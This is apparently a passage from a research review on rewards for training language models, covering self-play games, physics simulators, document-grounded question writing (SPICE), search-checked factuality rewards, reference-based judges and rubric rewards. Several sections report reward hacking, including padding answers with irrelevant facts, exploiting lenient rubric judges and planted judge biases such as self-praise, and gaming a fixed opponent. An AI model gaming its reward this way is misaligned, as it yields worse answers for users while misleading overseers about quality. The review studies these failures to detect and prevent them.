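OPT-Zero came close to StepORLM, which averaged 83.9% after training on 50,000 examples prepared with experts and GPT-4o. When the models had to write code for unfamiliar solvers, StepORLM scored below 5% on every test set, while OPT-Zero mostly stayed above 75%. On problems of industrial size, training raised the accuracy of the stronger Gemma-4-31B only from 8.9% to 11.7%, or from 19 to 25 of 213 problems.

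### Games with an undisputed winner

A game's rules determine who wins, so there is no need to translate words into equations. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one model plays both sides of noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker, and a simple negotiation game. The winner's moves receive a reward of 1 and the loser's −1. Both update the same weights, so the opponent improves along with the player.

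After 400 training steps, Liu and colleagues tested the models on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same starting models on 25,000 games played by the larger Qwen3-32B.

| Starting model | Before | After copying expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
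| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat copying in every case, but it added about ten points to the two Qwen base models and only one or two to models that already had instruction or reasoning training. Part of the larger gain may therefore come from general practice at working through questions, which ordinary further training also provides.

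The control experiments show that correct outside scoring isn't enough to make training work well. Training collapsed when the model played an opponent that moved at random, although the rules still scored every game correctly. When the model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from zero to 62.5%, but its benchmark scores improved less than with self-play. Liu and colleagues conclude that it had learned to exploit that one opponent's patterns of play.

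The first player in noughts and crosses has an advantage, so a model rewarded equally for every win is partly rewarded for moving first. SPIRAL corrects for this by subtracting the average result for each role in each game before updating the model. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its benchmark average fell from 44% to 40%.

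### LURE: a chase in name only

Yu, Chen and Tan (2026), in *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit*, describe their system, LURE, as a game of pursuit and evasion. No game rules decide a winner, however. An "evader" chooses how difficult the next task should be, and a program generates a task at that level. A "pursuer", made up of one model that plans and another that carries out the plan, attempts it eight times while a program checks each step. If *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, the evader's reward is

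min(p, 1 − p) − a penalty for repeating the same kind of task

This is highest when half the attempts succeed. R-Zero has a similar target, but in LURE a human-written program creates each task along with the means to check it, so labels don't become less reliable as tasks get harder.

The tasks were answering questions about invented family trees, writing to instructions that a program can check, and solving logic grids. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, LURE raised accuracy from 25.0% to 65.8% on the family questions and from 11.6% to 16.9% on the grids, but accuracy on the writing task fell from 63.0% to 61.2%. A control that kept training on the first round's tasks reached only 37.5% on the family questions. Removing the learned choice of difficulty lowered accuracy by an average of 10.6 points across the three tasks, the largest drop in any ablation.

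Almost none of this carried over to nine other benchmarks, where the average rose from 34.1% to 34.7%. Like the instruction-tuned Llama in SPIRAL, the starting model had already learned to answer questions, which left less to gain from general practice.

Yu and colleagues also found that a prompt in their own evaluation had contained the solved logic grid. A model trained with R-Zero scored 68.0% on 300 puzzles with the solution in the prompt and 6.0% after the team removed it. The checking program was correct both times, but the first score measured the ability to copy.

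### From simulated physics to olympiad problems

A physics simulator can supply answers to new questions. Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, randomly combined blocks, pulleys, springs and other parts, and ran each arrangement in the MuJoCo simulator. Templates turned the results into questions such as "What is the velocity of block A at time 3 s?" The model earned a reward if its answer was within 5% of the simulated value.

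Most models trained on about 6,400 such questions and no real physics problems. The test consisted of 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad.

| Starting model | Simulated questions, before → after | Olympiad problems, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.8% → 12.5% | 5.7% → 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7% → 16.3% | 10.7% → 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.0% → 17.0% | 16.1% → 20.5% |
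| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.9% → 21.9% | 19.8% → 25.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.8% → 17.4% | 35.6% → 40.0% |

The middle three models gained 40% to 50% as much on olympiad problems as on simulated questions. The smallest model gained about equally on both, and Qwen3-30B gained more on the olympiad problems. These ratios are rough because, with 77 olympiad problems, a gain of 5.4 points is only about four more correct answers. The 32B model also improved on larger test sets, gaining 3.3 points on 512 textbook problems and 17.9 on questions from an Indian entrance exam.

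The simulator's calculations are approximate, so the reward allows a 5% error. Some simulated scenes also went wrong, for example when a block hit a pulley or slid off its surface. The questions did not mention these events, so the program looked for sudden jumps in acceleration and discarded everything after them.

A more damaging problem was that bad reasoning could sometimes reach the correct simulated answer. For example, if a block rests on a sliding wedge, a model may wrongly treat the two as one solid object and still get the right number. To filter out such questions, the team removed or glued together parts of each scene, reran the simulation, and dropped the question if the answer did not change. The filter removed only about 15% of the questions, but without it the smallest model reached just 7.1% on the olympiad problems, losing about four-fifths of its gain.

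The olympiad problems are real exam questions, but their answers come from the same idealised mechanics as the simulator. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a model trained this way would predict how real objects behave.

### A learned simulator tested against experiments

In *rbio1*, Istrate, Milletari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to predict whether suppressing one gene in a cell changes the activity of another. The reward came from laboratory results in some runs and, in others, from a small neural network that had learned from experiments on three types of cell and predicted the results for a fourth. The team then compared the language model's answers with real experiments on that fourth type.

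Training on the network's predictions worked about as well as training on laboratory results from the other three cell types. The model trained on predictions found more of the real effects and correctly ruled effects out at a similar rate. Combining both kinds of reward worked better than either alone. The network's predictions are independent of the language model's weights, but they can be systematically wrong. Biohub's *Reasoning with cells*, its developers' account of the project, acknowledges that such "soft" rewards risk producing an inaccurate model. The comparison with real experiments guards against this, but only for the kinds of cell and gene effect it covers.

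### Searching without retraining

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses an outside score without changing the language model's weights. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the system keeps a collection of programs, has a language model modify some of the better ones, and scores the new versions with an evaluator that the user usually provides. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with top scores return to the collection. A flawed score can spoil one search, but it doesn't change how the language model behaves on the next task.

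The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication and circuit design among AlphaEvolve's applications. Writing the scoring function can be a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

*Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the scoring program with a language-model judge. Its system, MADE, splits a request into yes-or-no requirements. GPT-4.1-nano writes four solutions, and GPT-4o marks them against the requirements and suggests changes. The next round builds on the better half.

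After three rounds on DevAI, a set of software projects, the share of requirements met rose from 48.5% to 61.9%. The share of projects completed in full fell from 3.6% to 1.8%, which is consistent with a drop from two of the 55 projects to one. That difference is too small to show a real decline, but the search did not complete more projects. On a test of difficult writing instructions, 95% of answers met every requirement, compared with 72% for a single attempt by GPT-4.1-nano.

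On two of the four benchmarks, the system's own judge gave the final marks, so the gains there may partly reflect its preferences. Zhao and colleagues found that the judge's marks changed little when they repeated the marking or added noise to the images, but consistent marks can still be wrong. MADE is also not a case of self-judgment, because GPT-4o is a stronger model than the one writing the solutions. For software and charts, the system also discards code that fails to run, which is a basic outside check.

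AlphaEvolve shows that a score computed by a program can guide a search to useful results, and MADE shows that a judge's score can raise the qualities the judge is asked about. Neither compares the two kinds of score on the same task, so neither shows whether an outside score is necessary. A direct test would run the same search twice, once with each kind of score, and check the final programs with hidden tests. Zhou's selection experiment on LiveCodeBench came closer, because it used hidden tests to check programs that a model had chosen by its own judgment.

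## Retrieved documents: the SPICE experiment

Simulators and solvers can check only answers that can be calculated. Documents cover almost any subject, but they can't be run like a program to check an answer. They have to be read, and in SPICE the model being trained reads them.

In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2025) had one model play two roles. As the Challenger, it reads a passage and writes a question with an answer based on the passage. As the Reasoner, it answers the question without seeing the passage. The team argues that systems like R-Zero, where a model invents problems from memory and labels them by vote, stagnate because factual errors build up and the problem writer has no information that the solver lacks.

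### Writing questions from a passage

The corpus held 20,000 documents, half of them about mathematics and half on general subjects. For each one, the Challenger chose between a multiple-choice question and one with a short answer, such as a whole number or a formula. A program threw out badly formatted questions, and the Reasoner attempted the others eight times. The Reasoner earned 1 for each answer that matched the Challenger's and 0 for any other. The Challenger's reward was

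exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² / 0.02)

where *p* is the share of the Reasoner's attempts that matched. The product p(1 − p) is the variance of the right-or-wrong scores, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the attempts succeed.

The Challenger earns 1.00 for four successes out of eight, 0.99 for three or five, 0.82 for two or six, 0.37 for one or seven, and 0.04 for none or all eight. A badly formatted question incurs a penalty of 0.1. Absolute Zero would give 0.875 for one success in eight, so SPICE discourages near-impossible questions much more strongly.

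As the Reasoner improves, the Challenger has to write harder questions to keep its success rate near half. One passage gave the diameters of the Sun (1,391,000 km) and the Moon (3,475 km) and the distance to the Sun (149,600,000 km), and explained that the two must look equally large for a solar eclipse. At step 50, the Challenger asked for the Moon's diameter. At step 480, it asked about an alien planet with a moon of the same diameter, 374,000 km away, that exactly covers a star as wide as the Sun. To find the distance to the star, the Reasoner has to see that the ratio of diameter to distance is the same for both bodies:

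distance = 1,391,000 × 374,000 / 3,475 ≈ 149.7 million km

The nearest of the four options was 149,600,000 km. Early in training, the Reasoner guessed that a star might be 1,000 times farther away than a moon and chose 374 million km. Later it set up the ratio and chose correctly.

To see whether both roles were improving, Liu and colleagues froze each role at step 200 and tested it against later versions of the other. The frozen Reasoner's success rate fell from 55% to 35% against later Challengers. On the frozen Challenger's questions, the success rate rose from 55% to 85% with later Reasoners.

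### Results on four base models

Liu and colleagues reran R-Zero and Absolute Zero with the published code. They also tried a "strong Challenger", a fixed 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that wrote questions from the same documents while they trained only the Reasoner. The table shows the gain in average score over seven mathematics and four general benchmarks. The OctoThinker models derive from Llama.

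| Base model | Untrained score | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Strong Challenger | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | +3.7 | +4.9 | +7.2 | +9.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | +3.3 | +3.5 | +2.6 | +5.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | +5.6 | +7.0 | +6.3 | +10.5 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | +9.4 | +8.9 | +7.7 | +11.9 |

SPICE came first every time, but methods with an outside signal did not always beat those without one. On OctoThinker-8B, R-Zero gained more from its own votes than Absolute Zero did from a Python interpreter. The strong Challenger also did worse than R-Zero on both 8B models, even though it used documents and a larger model to write questions. Its questions could not adapt to the Reasoner, which may have mattered more than where the answers came from.

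SPICE's lead over R-Zero shrank when another team repeated the comparison. In *WIST*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the same four base models and found SPICE ahead by 0.5 to 2.7 points, compared with 2.4 to 5.4 in the original study. On Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Zero gained 7.3 points and SPICE gained 8.5. Their version of SPICE used only the mathematics documents. This restriction lowered SPICE's score by 1.7 points in Liu and colleagues' own tests, so the smaller corpus explains only part of the change.

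WIST replaces the fixed corpus with pages from the open web. It beat SPICE on three of the four models but scored 0.7 points lower on the smallest. Li and colleagues attribute the lower score to the small model's difficulty with noisy pages.

In medicine, *CasePlay* (2026) reports an even smaller effect. Brief fine-tuning on examples made from published case reports raised Qwen3-8B-Base from 41.0 to 63.1 on seven benchmarks. Training with SPICE on the case reports then raised the score to 63.7, while R-Zero lowered it to 62.4. As with the instruction-tuned models in the game experiments, the earlier training had left less room for improvement.

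### How much of the gain needs the documents

The most direct evidence is an ablation in which Liu and colleagues ran SPICE on Qwen3-4B-Base with and without its document corpus. The score rose from 35.8 to 40.7 without the corpus and to 43.9 with it. Training without documents therefore produced 4.9 of the 8.1 points gained, or about 60%, and the documents account for the other 3.2.

The main comparison gives 44.9 for the full method, a point higher than the ablation does, and Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference. Using the higher figure lowers the share of the gain that needs no documents to 54%.

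| Version of SPICE, Qwen3-4B-Base | Average score |
|---|---|
| No documents | 40.7 |
| General documents only | 41.7 |
| Multiple-choice questions only | 42.0 |
| Mathematics documents only | 43.2 |
| R-Zero's formula for the Challenger's reward | 43.6 |
| Short-answer questions only | 43.7 |
| With documents, in the corpus ablation | 43.9 |
| Full method, in the main comparison | 44.9 |

With general documents alone, the model scored only one point higher than with no documents. Removing the short-answer questions lowered the score by 2.9 points, nearly as much as removing the corpus did in the ablation. Each figure appears to come from a single run, so one-point differences may be noise.

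The documents both give the Challenger subjects to ask about and supply the answers. The ablation removes both, so the 3.2 points could come from more varied practice, more accurate labels, or both. More varied practice is a real possibility, since R-Diverse kept R-Zero improving for five rounds by making its problems more varied while still labelling them by vote. To separate the two effects, a team could keep the questions that SPICE writes from documents but label them by a vote of the Reasoner's own answers.

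The comparison with other systems is even harder to interpret because they differ in much more than the corpus. SPICE trained on eight answers per question, R-Zero on five and Absolute Zero on one, and all three used different reinforcement-learning algorithms. Absolute Zero trained only on coding tasks. R-Zero's score is the best it reached within five rounds, and its performance declined after that peak.

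Another test, which swaps the Challenger's reward formula, should have isolated one of these differences. But the scores listed for Absolute Zero's formula match those of the complete Absolute Zero system on all 11 benchmarks, so they probably come from that system and not from a version of SPICE. The score without documents, 40.7, also equals Absolute Zero's average, though that may be a coincidence.

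### The answer key the model writes for itself

SPICE counts as an externally grounded loop, but its grounding is much weaker than that of Absolute Zero, where Python computes every answer. In SPICE, the model reads the passage and writes what Liu and colleagues call the "gold" answer. The model is prompted to quote the relevant lines and to solve its own question as a student would, but the program checks only the format.

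The eclipse question shows how much the answer key can depend on the model's own work. The figure of 149,600,000 km comes from the passage, which gives it as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. It correctly answers the question about the alien planet only because the Challenger chose a suitable distance for the moon. If the Challenger had miscalculated that distance, the key would have been wrong even though the number was in the text.

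Models make such mistakes. In *MemBuilder* (2026), three graduate students checked 100 question-answer pairs generated from long dialogues and judged 92 of the answers correct. Six of the eight errors involved dates or times. Smaller models can fail at much simpler reading. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) asked Qwen2.5-3B who directed *Schindler's List* and gave it a passage containing the answer. The model answered "Liam Neeson", another name in the passage.

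A wrong key does no direct harm to the Reasoner if none of its eight attempts match it, because they all score 0. A wrong key is dangerous when it matches a mistake that the Reasoner makes about half the time. The Challenger then earns the full reward for the question, and the Reasoner learns to give the wrong answer more often. As in OPT-Zero, the two roles may well make the same mistakes. Wrong keys would also lower the Reasoner's success rate, so the fall from 55% to 35% in the frozen-Reasoner test doesn't prove that the questions became harder. Liu and colleagues do not report how many keys were right.

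In *DARC*, Fan, Ye and Lin (2026) try to make the labels more reliable. A copy of the model answers each question several times with access to the document. The most frequent answer becomes the label, and the program drops questions whose answers vary too much. This filters out occasional misreadings, but a misreading that the model makes every time would still become the label. DARC did better than a rerun of SPICE on three base models, but it also trains the question writer differently, so the voting may not be the reason.

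A question that the Reasoner answers correctly about half the time can still be a poor one. *CasePlay* examined questions that SPICE had written from case reports and that the Reasoner answered correctly half the time. A judge gave 31.3% of them low marks for the reasoning they required and the quality of their options. Training on the better-rated questions raised the average score by 1.2 points, compared with 0.4 points for a random selection of the half-success questions.

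Even a model that read a document perfectly would pick up anything false or misleading in it. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text stating that the novel *1984* was published in 1949. A model that relies on this text to answer when the book was written may also say 1949, although Orwell wrote it in 1948. The team had people label each sentence of many answers for agreement with the supporting documents and for truth, and trained a reward model to judge agreement first and then truth.

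This helped only a little. The new model had an F1 score of 0.34 for finding false sentences, compared with 0.32 for one trained on truth labels alone. F1 combines the share of false sentences that the model flags with the share of flagged sentences that are actually false, and a perfect score is 1.

### Evidence fetched at judging time

SPICE sets the answer before the Reasoner starts writing. That doesn't work for a request such as "tell me about this person", which has many good answers. An alternative is to let the model write freely and then look up the claims it made.

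Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in this way. For each answer, a separate 70-billion-parameter Llama model lists the factual claims, a program searches Google for evidence on each one, and the larger model decides whether the results support it. The original version of this procedure took about two minutes per answer. Running the steps in parallel brought that below five seconds, fast enough for reinforcement learning. The reward for a properly formatted answer is

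R = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

*T* is the number of claims, and *F* is the number that the search results support. *W* is 1 if the base model prefers the answer over one it wrote itself, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights on detail and relevance.

With the first term alone, a model can score well by making only a few safe claims. An answer with three claims, all supported, scores 3/4 = 0.75, while one with 29 supported claims out of 40 scores 29/41 = 0.71. The second term rewards detail, but a model can exploit it by padding its answer with true statements about something else. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law.

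The table gives averages over six benchmarks. GPT-4o judged how often each trained model's answer was better than the base model's.

| Training | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

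The version that rewarded accuracy and relevance became the main model. Its answers contained 23% more supported claims than the base model's and half as many unsupported ones. The run that rewarded accuracy and detail had the best factual scores but the least useful answers, a clear case of reward hacking even though web pages supported the claims. Rewarding relevance fixed this but relied on a small amount of self-judgment, because the base model judged relevance.

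Chen and colleagues measured final accuracy with the same checking method but different models, and no people checked the results. Some of the gain could therefore come from phrasing claims in a way that automatic checkers tend to accept.

In a later comparison, the benefit depended heavily on the model. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applied a search-based reward to four models and scored them on a combination of accuracy and detail. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 61.5 to 68.0 and Qwen3-14B from 67.5 to 69.2, but Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B each fell by about half a point.

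A single score for a long answer gives the model little information about which claims were wrong. Luo and colleagues got better results by applying the search evidence to each step of the model's reasoning. They labelled each step as reliable or unreliable, had GPT-5 remove or soften anything in the answers that depended on unreliable steps, and fine-tuned the model on the labelled reasoning and edited answers. This improved all four models by 2.6 to 10.3 points.

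### Recognising a fact and recalling it

Search would be unnecessary if models could reliably recognise false claims on their own. Song and colleagues found almost no generation-verification gap on trivia questions, which suggests that models can't. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) reports a more favourable result from a different test.

Researchers fine-tuned eight models on 150 invented facts, each worded in ten different ways. One fact was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. During training, they asked every model both to produce the fact ("What is the cure?") and to verify it ("Is Hoibalbali the cure?"), and some of the verification questions named a wrong candidate. All eight models learned to verify the facts before they learned to produce them, and in most models the gap closed with more training. When the models then trained on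 unrelated facts, their ability to produce the old ones collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly.

Frontier models show a similar pattern on real facts. GPT-5.4 recalled the final score of a basketball game from around 2013 about half the time. It accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time, a discrimination of 0.68. The gap between recall and recognition was smaller for recent, well-documented games, and there was little gap for old lottery numbers, which the model could neither recall nor recognise. More reasoning effort did not close the gap.

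This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues, because the researchers supplied the false candidates in these tests. A model that judges itself has to reject false answers that it gave enough probability to generate, as in the trivia experiment, and those are harder to catch.

Changing facts cause a further problem. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a new answer to an old question, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 had similar trouble with weekly music charts. When judging whether a song held a given rank, they rejected random top-ten songs more often than songs that had held that rank a week earlier or later. A self-judged loop would reward both the current answer and the outdated one, whereas a dated document could show which answer is current.

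## Reference answers and rubrics for open-ended work

In SPICE, the model that wrote each question also wrote the answer key. Reference answers and rubrics can instead come from people or from a model other than the one being trained.

### Judging with and without a reference

In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a reference answer helps a judge. They collected 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, each with a reference answer, one correct model answer and one wrong one. At least two people labelled every answer. Language models then judged the answers with and without the reference in the prompt. Because half the answers are correct, discrimination is twice the accuracy minus one.

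| Judge | Accuracy with reference | Accuracy without | Discrimination with reference | Discrimination without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.0% | 75.8% | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 75.0% | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.2% | 44.5% | −0.12 | −0.11 |

With a reference answer, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged more accurately than the 32-billion-parameter one did without it. The smallest Llama model did not benefit from a reference answer, probably because it could not carry out the comparison at all.

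Math-verify, a widely used fixed program for comparing mathematical answers, did worse than most of the judges. It was right 67.0% of the time, and little better than chance on multiple-choice and text answers. The judges also made mistakes, such as rejecting a correct list of values because its order differed from the reference, or a correct formula because it was not in its simplest form.

Yan and colleagues also built a harder set of 1,000 answers on which five models had split three to two. The best judges reached 87.9%, while Qwen3-32B reached 71.8%. That is only 0.9 points more than a judge would score by rejecting every answer, since 709 of them are wrong. However, Qwen3-32B was one of the five models whose disagreements defined the set, which puts it at a disadvantage.

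Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with five scorers: math-verify and four language models. The language models that judged well on the benchmark produced larger gains on mathematics tests, and weak judges could leave the trained model worse than before. These results apply to questions with short answers, since the researchers excluded proofs and open-ended questions.

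### Questions the judge cannot answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's ability to grade answers to a question is closely tied to whether it can answer the question itself. A high average score can hide poor grading on the questions the judge can't answer. Suppose a judge can answer 80% of the questions in a test. It agrees with experts on 95% of the answers to those questions, but on only 60% of the answers to the rest. Its overall agreement is 88%, even though it is unreliable on the hard questions, where a model in training has the most to learn.

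Krumdick and colleagues recommend giving the judge a correct reference written by a person. The reference's quality can matter more than the judge's strength. Qwen 2.5 7B with better references agreed with human annotators more closely than GPT-4o did with references written by a model. Mistakes in a model-written reference carry over into the judge's grading, as mistakes in the judge's own solutions did under the commit-first rule.

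A judge may also disregard the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took questions from four datasets and replaced each reference with a false one. For each question, they wrote one answer that agreed with the true reference and one that agreed with the false one. The judge had to grade against whichever reference it received, so it should have accepted the false answer when given the false reference.

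On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% with the true references to 49.8% with randomly chosen false ones. A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%. Judges often rejected answers that matched the false reference, and accuracy fell most on these answers.

Larger judges were not consistently more resistant, and neither detailed instructions nor a prompt to reason step by step solved the problem. Lee and colleagues call the problem a fundamental limitation, but models trained to reason did much better in their tests. Qwen3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3% on SciQ, while its reasoning version fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%. GPT-5 lost less than three points on every dataset.

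Ignoring a false reference may even be useful in training, but the greater danger is that a judge ignores a correct one. Lee and colleagues also tested judges on questions where the judge's own answer differed from the true reference. The judges graded about as accurately with the true reference as they did with their own answer as the reference. They seem to override a reference mainly when they have firm knowledge that contradicts it, which would also explain why the largest drops were on SciQ, where the facts are stable and well known.

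This supports Krumdick and colleagues' remedy, since a judge is less likely to have firm knowledge about a question it cannot answer. The remaining risk is that a judge has firm but outdated knowledge, as when Davidson and colleagues' models kept accepting replaced facts.

### What a comparison can miss

A long answer can agree with the reference on everything it mentions and still omit half of what matters. Xinran Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested whether judges detect such omissions. The main test used 200 ambiguous questions whose reference answers cover several readings. For each question, the judge saw a copy of the reference and an answer that covered only half of the readings.

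The direction in which a model compares an answer with the reference affects how often it detects omissions. When GPT-4.1 listed the claims in the answer and looked for each one in the reference, it flagged 16% of the half-answers as incomplete. When it listed the claims in the reference and looked for each one in the answer, it flagged 87%. The same change raised Claude Opus 4.6's rate from 55.5% to 95%. The half-answers were artificial, so these figures may not carry over to ordinary omissions.

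The second method has the opposite weakness. The judge does not check claims in the answer that are not in the reference, so an answer could cover every point in the reference and add several false claims without the judge catching them. A judge that listed the claims in both the answer and the reference did worse on the half-answers than one that listed only the reference's claims, and it used more tokens.

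### Scoring one answer with a rubric

A rubric resembles the second method, because most of its criteria describe something the answer should include. If a patient with a sore throat and mild fever asks whether to take antibiotics, the rubric might have four criteria, with a negative weight for something the answer should avoid.

| Criterion | Weight | Does the answer meet it? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
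| Explains that viruses cause most sore throats and antibiotics do not treat them | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Names at least two warning signs that need urgent care | 4 | No, it names only one | 0 |
| Suggests a way to relieve the pain | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Recommends taking leftover antibiotics | −5 | No | 5 |

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a common form of the reward:

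reward = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) / sum of all weights

with negative weights counted as positive. The answer earns 12 of 16 points, or 0.75. An empty answer would earn 5/16, or 0.31, for avoiding the bad advice. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, instead subtracts points for undesirable content and divides by the positive weights alone. On that scale, the same answer scores 7/11, or 0.64, and an empty one scores 0.

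The score can be too high because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric lacks one. If the judge counts the single warning sign as enough, the reward rises from 0.75 to 1.00 even though the criterion is sound. Now suppose the answer names two signs but also tells the patient to take full doses of paracetamol and acetaminophen together. These are two names for the same drug, so the advice would double the dose. The reward is still 1.00 even though the judge has applied every criterion correctly, because none of them covers this mistake.

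### Who writes the criteria and what training gains

HealthBench contains 5,000 medical conversations, each with its own criteria written by physicians. Writing criteria this way is expensive, so training sets often use model-generated ones. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) groups *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) with methods that construct a rubric for each prompt, have an evaluator check responses against the criteria, and turn the verdicts into a reward. The survey's classification ranges from methods that apply the same written principles to every prompt to methods that change the criteria during training in response to the model's outputs. Changing the criteria this way risks a feedback loop between the rubric and the model.

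Training on rubrics can raise scores on rubrics the model has not seen. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts from sources other than HealthBench. The training criteria came from RubricHub, a collection of rubrics generated automatically from reference responses. The model's score on a sample of 1,000 HealthBench conversations rose from 0.214 to 0.316, with GPT-4.1 judging whether its answers met criteria written by physicians.

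Much of this gain may come from learning what to include. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the untrained model's prompt, three stronger judges gave its answers a reward of 0.75, compared with 0.25 without the rubric. None of the trained models reached 0.75 without seeing the rubric. The comparison favors the untrained model, since many criteria state the facts the answer should contain, but it shows that this model could already write answers that met most of the criteria.

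### When the judge misapplies the rubric

To separate errors by the judge from omissions in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues trained two copies of the model in each of two fields, medicine and science. One copy received its rewards from GPT-4o-mini and the other from GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same answers with the same rubrics, but its scores never affected training.

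Every 25 training steps, the team identified the criteria that the training judge had just begun to accept, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly accepted criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly accepted criteria

With GPT-4o-mini, the share of newly accepted criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini in the same way.

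The two judges had seemed much closer on a fixed set of answers. Measured against medical experts' verdicts, GPT-4o-mini had an average F1 score of 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B had 80.2, about the same as the panel members. But GPT-4o-mini produced roughly seven times as many of these errors in training, so accuracy on fixed answers was again a poor guide to how a judge would perform there.

The judges made three kinds of error about equally often. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, as with the single warning sign, treated implied points as if they were stated, and accepted related points in place of the required ones. The stronger judge made fewer errors, but the proportions hardly changed between judges or during training.

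The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini reached its best HealthBench score, 0.293, at step 200. By step 450 the score had fallen to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain, while the reward kept rising.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. In all four runs, this gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training, but not to find what a rubric omits, because the gap is measured on answers written to satisfy that rubric.

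*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that a judge's bias can cause this kind of damage. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench rubrics with an ordinary judge and, in other runs, added 0.5 to the reward whenever the answer had a chosen irrelevant feature. The HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 without the bonus, but fell to 36.1 when the model received the bonus for praising its own answer.

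The model failed to exploit two of the eight biases that the team planted. On an instruction-following dataset, it began to exploit a preference for certain words by about step 116, but took until about step 478 to exploit the preference for self-praise. Early in training, the words had appeared slightly more often in good answers than in bad ones, so the model had already been learning to use them, while self-praise had appeared more often in bad answers.

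### When the rubric omits what matters

The second problem remains even with a better judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with those of the base model on 500 prompts. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but judges from the same panel preferred the base model on 78.4% when they did not.

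The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained model's answers were more complete but worse in every other respect. All three judges agreed that overall quality had fallen.

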